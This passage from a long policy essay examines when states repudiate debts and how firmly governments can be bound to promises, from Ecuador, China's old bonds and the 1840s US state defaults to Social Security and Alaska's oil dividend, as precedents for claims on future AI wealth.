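Ecuador came closest to doing what the objection predicts. In 2007 President Rafael Correa appointed a commission to audit the public debt, and in November 2008 it reported illegality in much of the borrowing. Correa then stopped paying bonds due in 2012 and 2030, with a face value of about $3.2 billion. The first payment he withheld was about $31 million, and the country had more than $4 billion in reserves, so the government could have paid, at least for some time, though oil prices had fallen sharply that autumn.

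Ecuador's case did not meet Sack's test. Civilian governments had contracted the debt, the commission worked for the debtor, and no independent tribunal reviewed its findings. Ecuador also kept paying a bond due in 2015, so it was choosing which creditors to pay. In 2009 it bought back about 91 percent of the repudiated bonds at 35 cents on the dollar, spending roughly $1 billion to retire $2.9 billion of debt. It borrowed heavily from China before returning to the international bond market in 2014 with a $2 billion issue at 7.95 percent. Calling the debt "illegitimate" probably helped Correa more with his voters than with his creditors, who sold because accepting the price was better than waiting.

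### China's bonds from before 1949

China's imperial government and the republic that followed it in 1912 sold bonds abroad to pay war indemnities, build railroads and cover ordinary spending. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Does China Have to Pay Qing Dynasty Bonds?* reports that the republic paid until 1939 and reaffirmed the debts in 1947. The Communist government repudiated them after taking power in 1949. The republic's government survives on Taiwan, where a 1992 law postpones payment until China is reunified.

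Nobody has a register of the owners, since most of the bonds belong to whoever holds the paper. Some owners are heirs of the original buyers, and others are collectors who bought the certificates online. The American Bondholders Foundation, a campaign group, claims to represent about 20,000 Americans and puts the debt at more than $1 trillion, a figure that depends on adjusting for gold and adding interest for most of a century.

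In *Jackson v. People's Republic of China*, holders of a 1911 railroad loan sued in Alabama. China ignored the case, and in 1982 the court awarded them about $41 million. China protested to the United States that the bonds were odious debts of a reactionary regime. The State Department, worried about relations with China, persuaded it to hire lawyers and supported its request to reopen the case. In 1984 the court set the judgment aside because the 1976 immunity law did not apply retroactively to the 1911 loan, and an appeals court agreed in 1986.

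The odious debt argument was weak for this loan because China got a railroad, even though the dynasty was unelected and anger at its railroad plans helped bring it down. The argument is stronger for an 1898 loan that paid the war indemnity China owed Japan, though that loan also secured the withdrawal of Japanese troops.

British holders did better, though they recovered only a small fraction of what they were owed. In June 1987 China agreed to pay Britain about $23.5 million (some accounts give the sum in pounds) to settle old bond and property claims. China wanted to borrow in London, as the Soviet Union had a year earlier. The United States had used its own leverage in 1979, when China paid $80.5 million for American property it had seized and Washington released a similar amount in frozen Chinese assets, but that settlement left out the bonds. China thus paid some foreign claimants and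 not others, depending on what their governments withheld and which claims they pressed.

In 2023 Noble Capital LLC, a month-old affiliate of the company suing Russia over tsarist bonds, sued China for more than $11.5 billion over old Chinese bonds. The bonds promised that no later loan would rank ahead of or equal to them. Noble Capital argued that China broke this promise by selling dollar bonds to American investors in 2020 and 2021, and that those sales let an American court hear the case. It also pointed out that China had waived immunity for suits "in connection with" the new bonds.

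Judge Amir Ali dismissed the suit on 15 September 2025. He found that Noble Capital's injury came from the failure to pay the old bonds, which took place in China. He relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that an American hurt at an Austrian railroad station could not sue Austria's railroad in the United States merely because she had bought her ticket there. He also found no connection between the new bonds and debts that China had rejected some seventy years earlier. Midpage (2025) notes that the dismissal was without prejudice, so it did not decide whether China owes the money. Even in a court with jurisdiction, Noble Capital would face time limits that ran out by 1972 at the latest.

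The company appealed in October 2025, and the case was still pending in September 2026, according to Kancelaria Skarbiec. When a landlord indirectly owned by China sued the company's lawyer, Kenneth Noble, for $99,500 in rent, he tried to offset the rent with Chinese bonds from 1937. A federal judge sent that case back to the housing court three times.

China could easily pay the $11.5 billion, which is about 0.4 percent of its foreign reserves of more than $3 trillion. It is also one of the two leading AI powers, so its refusal is the closest existing case of a state that controls AI rejecting old claims it could afford to pay. The refusal does not seem to hurt its credit. In November 2024 China sold $2 billion of dollar bonds at yields only 1 to 3 basis points above those of US Treasury bonds. A defender of the reputation theory can fairly reply that investors judge Beijing by the loans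 it took out itself. If so, a revolution can wipe out a country's debts without damaging the new government's credit, at least after enough time has passed.

### Which changes make a new debtor?

| Political change | Who owes the old debts under the usual rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution | The same state, under its new government | Russia and China refused, and later paid a few claimants a little |
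| Annexation | Usually the new sovereign, except for debts raised to fight it | The United States settled Texas's debts, and Britain paid the Boers' prewar debts but not their war debts |
| Break-up | The successor states, in shares they negotiate | Turkey and others divided the Ottoman debt |
| Seizure of power inside the same constitution | The same state, with no change at all | Hitler's government acknowledged the Dawes loan and then chose whom to pay |

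Legally, a revolution or seizure of power does not create a new debtor. Revolutionaries have often acted as if it did, and have mostly gone unpunished. A leader who used AI to take control of an existing government would have a weaker excuse for repudiating its debts, because it would be hard to argue that an elected parliament had borrowed without the people's consent. He would also need an excuse less, since he would already control the legislature and perhaps the courts, and could cut old claims by passing laws.

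The doctrine could matter more for promises that such a leader made himself. He might sell shares in future AI income to raise money, or promise them to the officials and officers who backed him. Under Taft's ruling, a restored government would owe money lent for legitimate public use, but could refuse to repay lenders who knew they were funding his seizure of power. Foreign governments could make the shares hard to sell by announcing in advance, as Jayachandran and Kremer propose, that no successor need honor them. But many of those governments would want access to his AI, which could make them reluctant to announce this.

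## American states that never paid, and the Confederacy's debt

Between 1841 and 1843, eight American states and the Territory of Florida stopped paying their debts, and several never paid what they owed. Unlike revolutionary governments, which can claim that someone else borrowed the money, they had run up these debts themselves, mostly within the previous ten years. They belonged to a rich and growing country whose Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts".

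### Nine governments stop paying

By 1841 the states owed $198 million, chiefly for canals, railroads and banks. *The market for American state government bonds* (Kim and Wallis, 2005) reports that foreigners, mostly British, held about half of it. More than half of the borrowing came after a banking panic in 1837, when one would expect lenders to have pulled back. *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation* (Wallis, Sylla and Grinath, 2004) traces this later borrowing to federal land policy. Western states could not tax land sold by the federal government until five years after the sale. Settlers and speculators bought record amounts in 1835 and 1836, so these states expected to have much more taxable land by 1841 and borrowed against the expected taxes.

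Indiana had sold many of its bonds on credit to eastern banks, and in August 1839 the largest of them, the Morris Canal and Banking Company, stopped paying the state. Construction halted, and the average value of land fell from $8.23 an acre in 1837 to $3.73 in 1842. That year Indiana collected about $393,000 in tax, or 0.36 percent of its $109 million in taxable property, but owed $500,000 in interest. If land had been worth $7.05 an acre, a tax rate of 0.4 percent would have raised about $632,000, more than the interest due. Indiana had already raised its rate to 0.4 percent, very high for the time, so it defaulted mostly because it could not pay.

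Pennsylvania defaulted in 1842 even though it could have paid. In 1835 its canals and railroads earned $684,000 in tolls, but it owed $1.17 million in interest. For seven years it borrowed more to cover the gap instead of taxing land, and it passed a proper property tax only in the year it defaulted. The tax raised $480,000 at first and $1.3 million in 1845, when Pennsylvania resumed payment with back interest.

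| Government | Debt in 1841 | Debt per person | Borrowed mainly for | Stopped paying | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | $12.8 million | $19 | Canals | January 1841 | Resumed in 1847, after creditors accepted a canal in place of half the debt |
| Florida | $4.0 million | $74 | Banks | January 1841 | Repudiated in 1842 |
| Mississippi | $7.0 million | $19 | Banks | March 1841 | Repudiated from 1842 |
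| Arkansas | $2.7 million | $27 | Banks | July 1841 | Resumed in 1869, then repudiated most of the debt |
| Michigan | $5.6 million | $26 | Canals and railroads | July 1841 | Resumed in 1846, but repudiated bonds for which it had not received the money |
| Illinois | $13.5 million | $28 | Canals and railroads | January 1842 | Resumed in 1846 and finished settling in the 1850s |
| Maryland | $15.2 million | $32 | Canals and railroads | January 1842 | Resumed in 1848 |
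| Pennsylvania | $33.3 million | $19 | Canals and railroads | August 1842 | Resumed in 1845 |
| Louisiana | $24.0 million | $68 | Banks | February 1843 | Accepted one bank's bonds, but told holders of $21 million of others to pursue the failed banks' borrowers first |

Michigan's disputed bonds and the whole debts of Florida, Mississippi and Arkansas totaled about $16 million, or 14 percent of what the nine governments owed. Adding Louisiana's $21 million raises the share to 31 percent. The 2004 paper counts five repudiators, but *Land, Debt, and Taxes*, by Wallis, Sylla and Grinath, counts four, probably because Louisiana never formally denied its debt.

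### Why voters refused the bank debts

Each repudiation involved a bank. Michigan's dispute was with eastern banks that took its bonds and failed before paying for them. The southern governments had borrowed to set up land banks. A planter mortgaged his land to the bank in return for shares in it. The state gave the bank state bonds, which the bank sold in New York or London, and the bank lent the proceeds to its shareholders, who bought more land and slaves. The bank's profits were supposed to cover the interest on the bonds so that taxpayers would never have to pay. Lenders thought the bonds very safe, and in 1832 the London bank Barings bought a whole Louisiana issue for more than its face value.

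When land prices fell, the planters stopped paying the banks and the banks stopped paying the bondholders. One Arkansas bank foreclosed on land it had valued at $856,335 and sold it for $80,235. Its 284 shareholders owed it $1.5 million. The states could now pay the bondholders only by taxing everyone for the benefit of a few hundred wealthy families. Florida's governor asked what right the shareholders had to make the whole people "groan under a load of debt for these institutions".

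Alabama's banks failed too, its debt was $26 a person, and some of its politicians wanted to repudiate, but the state brought back direct taxes in 1842 and paid. Alabama had run its main bank itself and pledged its own credit from the start, which probably made the debt harder to disown. Whether voters thought the public had received the money seems to predict repudiation better than the size of the debt does.

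### Mississippi's two bond issues

Mississippi issued $2 million of bonds for the Planters' Bank, chartered in 1830, and $5 million for the Union Bank in 1838. The Union Bank's managers turned about $7.6 million of borrowed money into assets, only $2.5 million of which earned anything, and hid the losses from the state. In February 1842, as Time recounted, the legislature denied any legal or moral obligation to pay the Union Bank bonds, arguing that the issue had been illegal from the start.

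Mississippi's constitution required the legislature to pass any law pledging the state's credit twice, in consecutive sessions. The legislature passed the Union Bank bill twice, but ten days after the second vote it amended the bill to reduce the issue and to forbid selling the bonds below face value. It passed the amended version only once. The Union Bank then sold the bonds to the Bank of the United States of Pennsylvania, which was to pay in instalments, although interest began at once. The Union Bank also promised to repay in London at 4 shillings and 6 pence to the dollar, so $1,000 became £225, which cost about $1,095 at the pound's gold value of $4.86. Mississippi argued that the instalments and the exchange rate each amounted to a sale below face value.

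These are weak reasons for not paying. Mississippi's own legislature and agents made the errors, and the investors who bought the bonds in London had no part in them. The Planters' Bank bonds had none of these defects, and Mississippi stopped paying them too. Wallis and colleagues think the state could have paid the Union Bank interest, $250,000 a year, from its property tax alone. The state presumably needed that tax for other things, so it would have had to raise it to pay the interest. But Mississippi owed no more per person than Indiana or Pennsylvania, and its planters were among the richest people in the country.

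Courts ruled against Mississippi on both bond issues, but the state still did not pay. In 1875 it amended its constitution to forbid payment of either, and the constitution of 1890, still in force, kept the ban. A later legislature therefore could not pay even if it wanted to.

### How the courts closed

The Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1795, bars suits in federal court against a state by citizens of other states or foreign countries. Congress proposed it after a South Carolinian's executor won a suit against Georgia for war supplies. The amendment does not mention a state's own citizens, so a Louisianan named Hans sued Louisiana for unpaid bond interest, citing the Constitution's ban on states impairing contracts. In *Hans v. Louisiana* (1890), the Supreme Court held that he could not sue either, reasoning that nobody who ratified the Constitution had meant to let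 individuals sue a state without its consent.

One state can still sue another. In 1879 New Hampshire passed a law that let its citizens assign their claims to it, so that it could sue on their behalf. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this approach in *State of New Hampshire v. State of Louisiana* (1883), because New Hampshire was only collecting for the claims' real owners.

Simon Schafer, a New York investor, then gave ten North Carolina bonds to South Dakota in 1901. He and his brother owned much of the issue, which had been in dispute for about thirty years, and had refused the compromise that nearly all the other holders accepted. In *South Dakota v. North Carolina* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that South Dakota owned the bonds outright and that Schafer's motive was irrelevant. It ordered North Carolina to pay or have the railroad shares it had pledged sold at auction. North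 Carolina paid South Dakota the full amount in 1905. A creditor could enforce a bond only by giving it away, and according to NCpedia's *South Dakota v. North Carolina*, the brothers finally took the smaller offer for the rest.

Virginia recovered more under the same exception. It sued West Virginia, which had broken away during the Civil War, for a share of Virginia's prewar debt. The Court awarded Virginia about $12.4 million in 1915, and West Virginia paid after the justices warned in 1918 that they would consider how to compel payment.

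Mississippi's creditors tried to collect through a foreign state. In 1933 Monaco, which had acquired $100,000 of the bonds, asked the U.S. Supreme Court for permission to sue. The Eleventh Amendment does not mention suits by foreign governments, but in *Principality of Monaco v. Mississippi* (1934) the Court unanimously held that the states, by joining the Union, had agreed to suits by one another but not by foreign countries. If California promised people a share of its tax revenue from AI companies and then stopped paying, state immunity would probably keep them from suing in federal court too.

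### Did lenders punish the refusers?

Creditors had no military or diplomatic help. When the Rothschilds asked Britain to protest before Mississippi repudiated, the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, replied that Britons who bought foreign securities "do so at their own risk" (quoted in Lemieux 2012, *The American States' Debt Crisis of the 1840s*). Trade sanctions were also impractical because Mississippi could sell its cotton through neighboring states.

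*Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default* (English 1996) uses the American state defaults to test whether states repay because creditors can threaten them or because they want to protect their reputation as borrowers. If states repaid only under threat, these states should not have repaid, because nobody could threaten them. According to English, most eventually repaid in full, and he concludes that they did so to keep their access to capital markets. This is the best single piece of evidence for the reputation theory in American history. "In full" overstates what Indiana repaid, though, because its creditors took a canal that never earned what they were owed.

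His argument also depends on ruling out other explanations, and he may have ruled out too many. Americans held the other half of the debt, and many of them voted. Barings quietly funded a campaign for repayment in Maryland. Pressure from inside the state, which Roos also found in modern debt crises, doesn't require tariffs or warships.

Lenders reacted to the defaults at first. American Heritage recounts that in 1842 the federal government, which owed none of this money, could not sell a loan in Europe. But *Credible Commitments and Constitutional Constraints* reports that many of the defaulters returned to the market fairly quickly and on good terms, and Louisiana was borrowing for railroads in the 1850s. Between 1842 and 1852 eleven states adopted constitutions that required a voter-approved tax increase whenever the state borrowed. The economist Brian Beach found that defaulters' bonds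 rose by 4 to 12 percent after such reforms, while other states gained nothing. Lenders evidently cared whether a state would pay, but they accepted a new rule about future debts as a partial substitute for paying the old ones.

### The Reconstruction bonds

After the Civil War, new southern governments, elected with the votes of freed slaves and protected by federal troops, borrowed heavily, mainly for railroads. White Democrats regained power in the 1870s and cancelled or cut much of this debt. Every former Confederate state defaulted, according to *Default, Borrowing Costs, and Fiscal Constitutions*. Georgia's constitution, like Mississippi's, was changed to ban payment.

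The repudiators called these "bayonet bonds" because the army had kept the borrowers in office. The 1926 newspaper article *What of Your Own Debts Uncle Sam?* repeated their argument that "strangers and scoundrels" had borrowed the money while the people's true representatives were shut out. Some of the fraud was real, as promoters bribed legislators and received bonds for railroad track they never laid.

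The claim about consent is much weaker. Black men could vote for these governments, so a larger part of the population had a say in their loans than in Mississippi's in the 1830s. The governments that cancelled the bonds were using fraud and violence to keep those voters from the polls. Virginia and Tennessee also cut debts that dated mostly from before the war, which nobody could blame on Reconstruction. (Virginia's cut had the support of many Black voters, who wanted the money for schools.)

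According to VQR, Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British Treasury, told Parliament in 1926 that Washington's demand for repayment of its war loans came with bad grace while Britons still held unpaid southern bonds. The bondholders recovered nothing as a result of his remark.

### The Confederacy's cotton loan

The Confederacy was a poor credit risk even apart from the war. Four of its states had refused to pay bank debts in the 1840s, and its president, Jefferson Davis, had defended Mississippi's repudiation. The Union sent Robert Walker, a former Mississippi senator, to London to remind investors of this.

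Investors lent to the Confederacy anyway because it offered cotton. In March 1863 the Paris banker Emile Erlanger sold £3 million of Confederate bonds, which paid 7 percent interest, at 90 percent of face value. A holder could exchange a £100 bond for 4,000 pounds of cotton, at 6 pence a pound. That cotton was worth about £333 in Liverpool, where the price was roughly 20 pence a pound. But the holder had to collect it inside the Confederacy and get it past the Union's naval blockade. Investors paid only £90 for such a bond, so they evidently doubted they could do this.

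The bonds' price followed the course of the war. After the Confederate defeats at Gettysburg and Vicksburg in July 1863, it had fallen by roughly half or more by December. By September 1864 it had about doubled, because cotton was still very expensive and war-weary Northerners might vote Abraham Lincoln out of office in November. Lincoln won, the Confederacy surrendered the following spring, and the bonds became worthless.

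The Confederacy kept paying interest on this loan until the last months of the war, even though in 1864 it forced its own citizens to exchange their paper money for low-interest bonds or lose a third of the money's value. It needed British ships and arms, while its own people had no other government to turn to. Both theories predict that it would favor its foreign lenders, because the same London market supplied the credit and the weapons.

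### What the Fourteenth Amendment protects and what it voids

The victors dealt with the debts of both sides in section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868. Its first sentence bars any questioning of the validity of the federal public debt, including pensions for Union soldiers. The second sentence forbids the United States or any state to pay any debt incurred in aid of the rebellion, or any claim for the loss of a slave. Slaveholders had valued the people they held at $3 billion or more, which exceeded the Union's war debt of about $2.7 billion.

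The Republicans who wrote it worried that a future majority of southerners and northern Democrats might pay the Confederacy's creditors or refuse to pay the Union's. The end of slavery gave the South more seats in Congress, because the Constitution had previously counted only three fifths of its slaves. The section guarded against a change in who held power, which a promise by one Congress could not have done.

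The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of the public debt did not settle what kind of money the government owed. Many people had bought Union bonds with wartime paper dollars worth much less than gold, and in 1868 Democrats campaigned to repay the principal of the main issue in paper. In 1869 Congress promised to pay in coin, which was generous to the bondholders. They were influential in the winning party, and the Treasury wanted to refinance the debt at lower interest, so the promise again fits both theories. Chief Justice Hughes cited the guarantee in *Perry* in 1935, but the bondholder who had sued still collected nothing extra.

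## Social Security and other promises a legislature can change

The Fourteenth Amendment protects Union soldiers' pensions along with the federal debt, but few other pensioners have such a guarantee. Most have only a statutory promise, which the legislature can amend. Social Security, the American public pension system, is the largest promise of this kind. In 1960 the Supreme Court had to decide whether Social Security gave people a claim that Congress could not take away.

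### Ephram Nestor's pension

Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913. He and his employers paid Social Security taxes for about 18 years, and in November 1955 he became eligible for $55.60 a month. In July 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. A 1954 law ended benefits for people deported on that ground, so his payments stopped.

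A lower court found that Nestor had an "accrued property right" to his pension, but in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice John Harlan wrote that a worker's benefit depended on his earnings record, not the amount of tax he had paid, so Nestor was not like someone who buys an annuity with premiums. Congress had also reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of the Social Security Act. Harlan thought Congress needed that freedom because nobody could predict the economy decades ahead.

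In his dissent, Justice Hugo Black replied that people who pay for insurance "usually think they are paying for insurance", not for flexibility. He accepted that Congress could close the system to new members or stop increasing what it owed existing ones. But he thought it could not take back what people had already paid for, as the U.S. Supreme Court had held in *Lynch v. United States* (1934).

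The amounts give Harlan's argument some support. At the tax rates of the time, Nestor could have paid at most about $700 in Social Security taxes, and his employers the same amount. An annuity like his was worth about $6,000 when his benefits stopped, so most of his pension would have come from younger workers' taxes.

### The protection that remains

After *Flemming*, Congress still cannot make a cut that is "patently arbitrary" and has no rational justification, or use a cut to punish people without a trial. Governments can easily pass both tests. Harlan suggested that Congress might have wanted pensioners to spend their benefits in the United States, where the spending would help the economy, and he held that it did not matter whether Congress had thought of this.

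Justice William Brennan showed that this explanation fitted the facts poorly. In 1954 Congress considered and rejected a general limit on benefits for people living abroad. The law it passed covered 14 of the 18 grounds for deportation, and the other four mostly involved no serious wrongdoing, such as needing public support because of an old illness. Brennan concluded that Congress was punishing people it disapproved of. He seems to have been right, even if Harlan was right that the pension was not property.

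The protection against arbitrary cuts has helped some people. In 1975 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a rule that gave benefits to widows with young children but not to widowers in the same position. If officials stop one person's benefit, she can also demand a hearing and then go to federal court. In 1976 the Court confirmed that disability benefits are property protected by due process, though officials may stop paying before the hearing. These procedural rights protect her from a mistake in her own case, but not from Congress lowering the benefit for everyone.

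### Promises that courts enforced

During the First World War, the U.S. government sold life and disability insurance to servicemen. In March 1933, Congress repealed the laws behind one kind of policy to save money. The Supreme Court held in *Lynch* that the policies were contracts, and therefore property under the Fifth Amendment, and that cancelling them was "an act of repudiation". It called veterans' pensions, by contrast, gratuities, meaning gifts that create no agreement.

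*Lynch* and *Flemming* are more alike than they first appear. The government subsidised the soldiers' insurance too, by paying for its administration and for the extra deaths that war caused. Congress could also amend the policies later, and in 1926 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed it to add a second beneficiary after a soldier's death, at the expense of the one he had first named. The main differences are that soldiers chose to buy their policies while workers had to pay a tax, and that Congress reserved the right to repeal Social Security but not to reduce the total it owed on the policies.

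A government can also owe money for changing a rule. In the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, the federal fund that insured deposits did not have enough money to close every failed bank, so regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take over failed ones. Suppose a failed bank owed its depositors 100 and had assets worth 90. Closing it would have cost the fund 10 in cash. If another institution took it over, regulators let the buyer record the missing 10 as an asset called goodwill, count it towards its legally required capital, and write it off over many years.

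In 1989 Congress stopped banks from counting this goodwill. According to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*, some of the buyers had to raise new capital quickly and many failed. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), seven Supreme Court justices held that the government had broken its contracts. Courts normally do not read a contract as giving up the government's power to make laws unless the wording is unmistakable. Justice David Souter found that this rule did not apply, because the government had only agreed to bear the cost if the law changed. Congress could still change the law, but the government had to pay damages when it did.

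In 2020, health insurers won a claim against the US government even though they had no contract. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the government to share the losses of insurers that set their premiums too low in the first three years of the new insurance markets. The government was to pay half of an insurer's costs between 103 and 108 percent of a target, and 80 percent of costs above that. Congress then barred the responsible agency from using its main funds for these payments, and the shortfall passed $12 billion.

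The Court ruled eight to one for the insurers. According to SCOTUSblog's *Moda Health Plan, Inc. v. United States*, the Court held that the law obliged the government to pay the full amount and that insurers could sue for it. Congress had refused to provide the money but had never repealed the obligation. *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), a note on the case by the law firm Gibson Dunn, adds that Congress can end such payments for the future if it does so clearly.

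| Kind of promise | Example | What Congress can do | What the holder can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Soldiers' insurance, savings banks' goodwill | Change the law and pay damages, or withdraw its consent to be sued | Damages, while the courts remain open to such suits |
| Law that orders payment of a set sum | Payments to health insurers | Repeal it clearly for the future | The full sum for past years |
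| Benefit that Congress has reserved the right to amend | Social Security | Reduce it, even for people already retired, unless the cut is irrational or a punishment | Whatever the current law provides |
| Gratuity | Veterans' pensions in 1933 | Withdraw it at any time | Nothing after that |

An appropriation is the legislature's permission to spend public money, not a promise to anyone. A government can therefore owe money that it has no permission to pay, which is why the insurers needed a court. A standing federal appropriation covers most court judgments against the United States, so the insurers were paid without another vote in Congress.

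### How Congress has cut benefits

Politicians call Social Security the "third rail", after a subway's electrified rail, because touching it is supposed to end a political career. In May 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed cutting the benefit for people who retired at 62 from 80 percent of the full amount to 55 percent, starting the following January. The Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0.

Two years later Congress made a cut of its own. The pension fund was within months of running short, and the 1983 amendments raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. Nobody born before 1938 was affected. The age rose in steps for later birth years and reached 67 for people born in 1960, who were 23 when the law passed and could not claim a pension until 2022. People born in 1960 who retire at 65 get 86.7 percent of the full benefit, while earlier generations got all of it. For those who retire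 at 62, the share fell from 80 percent to 70.

People who had already retired lost less. Congress permanently delayed their yearly cost-of-living increase by six months, which reduces benefits by about 2 percent when inflation is 4 percent. It also began to tax benefits, which had been tax-free under early Treasury rulings listed in the Social Security Administration's *Other Legal Rulings*. The tax applied to single people with incomes above $25,000. Congress never adjusted that threshold for inflation, so the tax reaches people with lower real incomes every year. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would now be more than $75,000.

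The next cut to Social Security benefits requires no vote. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the retirement fund can pay full benefits until 2032, after which its income would cover 78 percent of them. The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026) puts the date in the fourth quarter, one quarter earlier than in last year's report. A pension of $2,000 a month would then drop to $1,560 for both current retirees and new claimants.

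Some reports give 2034 instead because they include the separate fund for disabled workers. On that basis, the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) projects that income will cover 83 percent of benefits in 2034 and 65 percent by 2100. But the Social Security Trustees note that the two funds are separate by law, so the later date assumes that Congress would let one pay for the other. Both funds depend mostly on a tax on wages, so if AI shifted income from workers to the owners of machines, the retirement fund could run out sooner even while the country grew richer.

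Retirees could sue for the missing 22 percent, as the insurers did, and argue that the law still entitles them to the full amount. They would probably lose, because the Social Security Act allows benefits to come only from the trust funds. The insurers won partly because their law had no such limit.

Retirees have more reason to rely on politics than on law. Congress acted just in time in 1983 and will probably act again before the pensions of tens of millions of voters fall by a fifth. Retirees have been paid every month without a property right in their benefits, whereas John Perry, who sued over the gold clause in his Liberty bond, collected nothing extra even though he had a constitutional right. But political protection depends on the claimant's political power. In 1983 Congress put most of the loss on people who would not notice it for decades. Nestor was not a citizen and was no longer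 in the country, and neither politics nor the law protected him. The sanctions theory predicts this outcome for people without a vote.

Until now, anyone who wanted to cut Social Security benefits has needed a majority in Congress, but in 2032 those who want to keep the benefits will need one instead. A Congress too divided to act would then allow the largest cut in the program's history.

### The Alaska dividend

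Alaska's yearly dividend to residents from its oil wealth is the closest precedent for a public dividend from AI. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution puts at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state must invest the principal and cannot spend it without another amendment, but it can spend the income. The state paid the first dividends, of $1,000 each, in 1982.

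An ordinary statute sets the formula for Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend. The state takes 21 percent of the fund's net income over the last five years, sets aside half of that, and divides it equally among eligible residents. In 2016 this came to an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker, facing a large budget deficit after oil prices fell, vetoed about half of the money. Each eligible resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000.

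Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. The constitution generally forbids the state to set aside revenue for a particular purpose, but the 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the money should be paid out automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto (Anchorage Daily News, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto*, 2017).

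The Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the state in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). It read the 1976 amendment as protecting money that goes into the fund, but not money that comes out. The drafters had hardly discussed setting aside the income, and nobody had told voters that they were approving it. The legislature had also appropriated the money for dividends every year since 1982. The court held that without a further amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

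Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that he had cut the dividend to preserve future dividends. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* reported a complaint that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that requires payment. The complaint proved accurate, as the state paid less than the formula required in every year from 2016 to 2025, although the legislature never repealed it. In 2025 residents received $1,000 instead of the roughly $3,800 the formula would have given them.

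Alaska's cuts to its oil dividend count against the idea that voters protect what they receive. Nearly every Alaskan adult gets the dividend, and in 2018 voters elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay it in full and make up the earlier cuts. The legislature refused, because the same oil wealth also pays for schools and roads, and Alaska has no state income tax to replace it. Alaskans had paid nothing towards the dividend, whereas American workers have paid Social Security taxes all their working lives and feel that the pension is theirs. A dividend from AI would be more like Alaska's, since its recipients would not have paid into it either.

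### Writing a stronger promise

A legislature that wanted to give people a firmer claim to a dividend could combine several devices.

| Device | What it adds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A law that the government "shall pay" a sum set by formula, with no limit to available funds and no reserved right to amend | People can sue for unpaid sums, as the insurers did | A later legislature can repeal it for the future |
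| A permanent appropriation | Money goes out without a yearly vote | An ordinary law can end it, and Alaska's constitution does not allow it |
| A contract with each person | The promise becomes property | The government can withdraw its consent to be sued |
| A promise of damages if the law changes | The government bears the cost of its own legislation | A court may find that the holder lost nothing, as in Perry's case |
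| A constitutional amendment that covers the payments themselves | Ordinary majorities cannot cut them | It is hard to pass, and someone has to enforce it |
| Transfer of shares or other assets to the people | They no longer depend on the state to pay | The state can still tax or regulate what they own |

A contract requires each side to give something, so a yearly check that people get simply for living in a place looks like a gratuity. To make it a contract, the government could ask people to pay a small premium, as soldiers did, or to give up an existing claim. Under *Lynch*, the government could still override the contract by using some "paramount power", which a court might find in a national emergency over AI. It could also tax the dividend at 50 percent, which would take back half of it without breaking the contract.

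Handing over the assets seems the strongest way to protect a promise from later legislatures. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives with about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, most of which went to Native-owned corporations. Those corporations can pay their shareholders without a vote in Congress. But the shareholders bear the business risk, and some of the corporations have done badly.

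With AI, the government would have to hand over the shares before they became very valuable. Voters may not want to give them up in a year when the state is short of money, and once AI companies are earning enormous profits, the people in control will have much more to lose by sharing them. Congress usually restricted the sale of shares in Native corporations so that poor holders would not sell early for very little. Anyone who designs an AI dividend would also have to decide whether to restrict sales, and a ban would deny holders the protection that foreign bondholders get from being able to sell to someone with more influence.

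## Claims on a state that controls AI

A state that came to control advanced AI would already owe money to the citizens and foreign central banks that held its bonds, and pensions to its retired workers. Researchers have also proposed new claims on the gains from AI, such as dividends set by statute, stakes in public funds and shares of AI profits promised by treaty.

| Claim | Who can change its terms | What the holder can do | Nearest precedent |
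|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds held at home | The legislature, if its own law governs them | Sell them, vote, or sue while the legislature allows it | The gold clauses cancelled in 1933 |
| Government bonds held by foreign central banks | The legislature, and a government that can freeze them | Negotiate, or sell them before a freeze | The end of gold payments to central banks in 1971 |
| AI dividend set by statute | The legislature, or an executive who can veto the money | Vote, or sue for sums already due if the law orders payment | Alaska's oil dividend |
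| Stake in a fund that the state owns | The legislature, within any constitutional limits | Vote | The Alaska Permanent Fund |
| Shares that people own themselves | The company, and the legislature through taxes and regulation | Sell them, vote as shareholders, or sue the company | Alaska Native corporations |
| Share of AI profits promised by treaty | The government that signed, and the legislature that provides the money | Negotiate, or go to arbitration if the treaty allows it | Panama's canal annuity and the Allied war debts |

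### From cash payments to control of the machines

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) imagine an economy in which AI and robots do the work and most income comes from owning them. They rank proposals for sharing that income by how much control each gives people over the machines.

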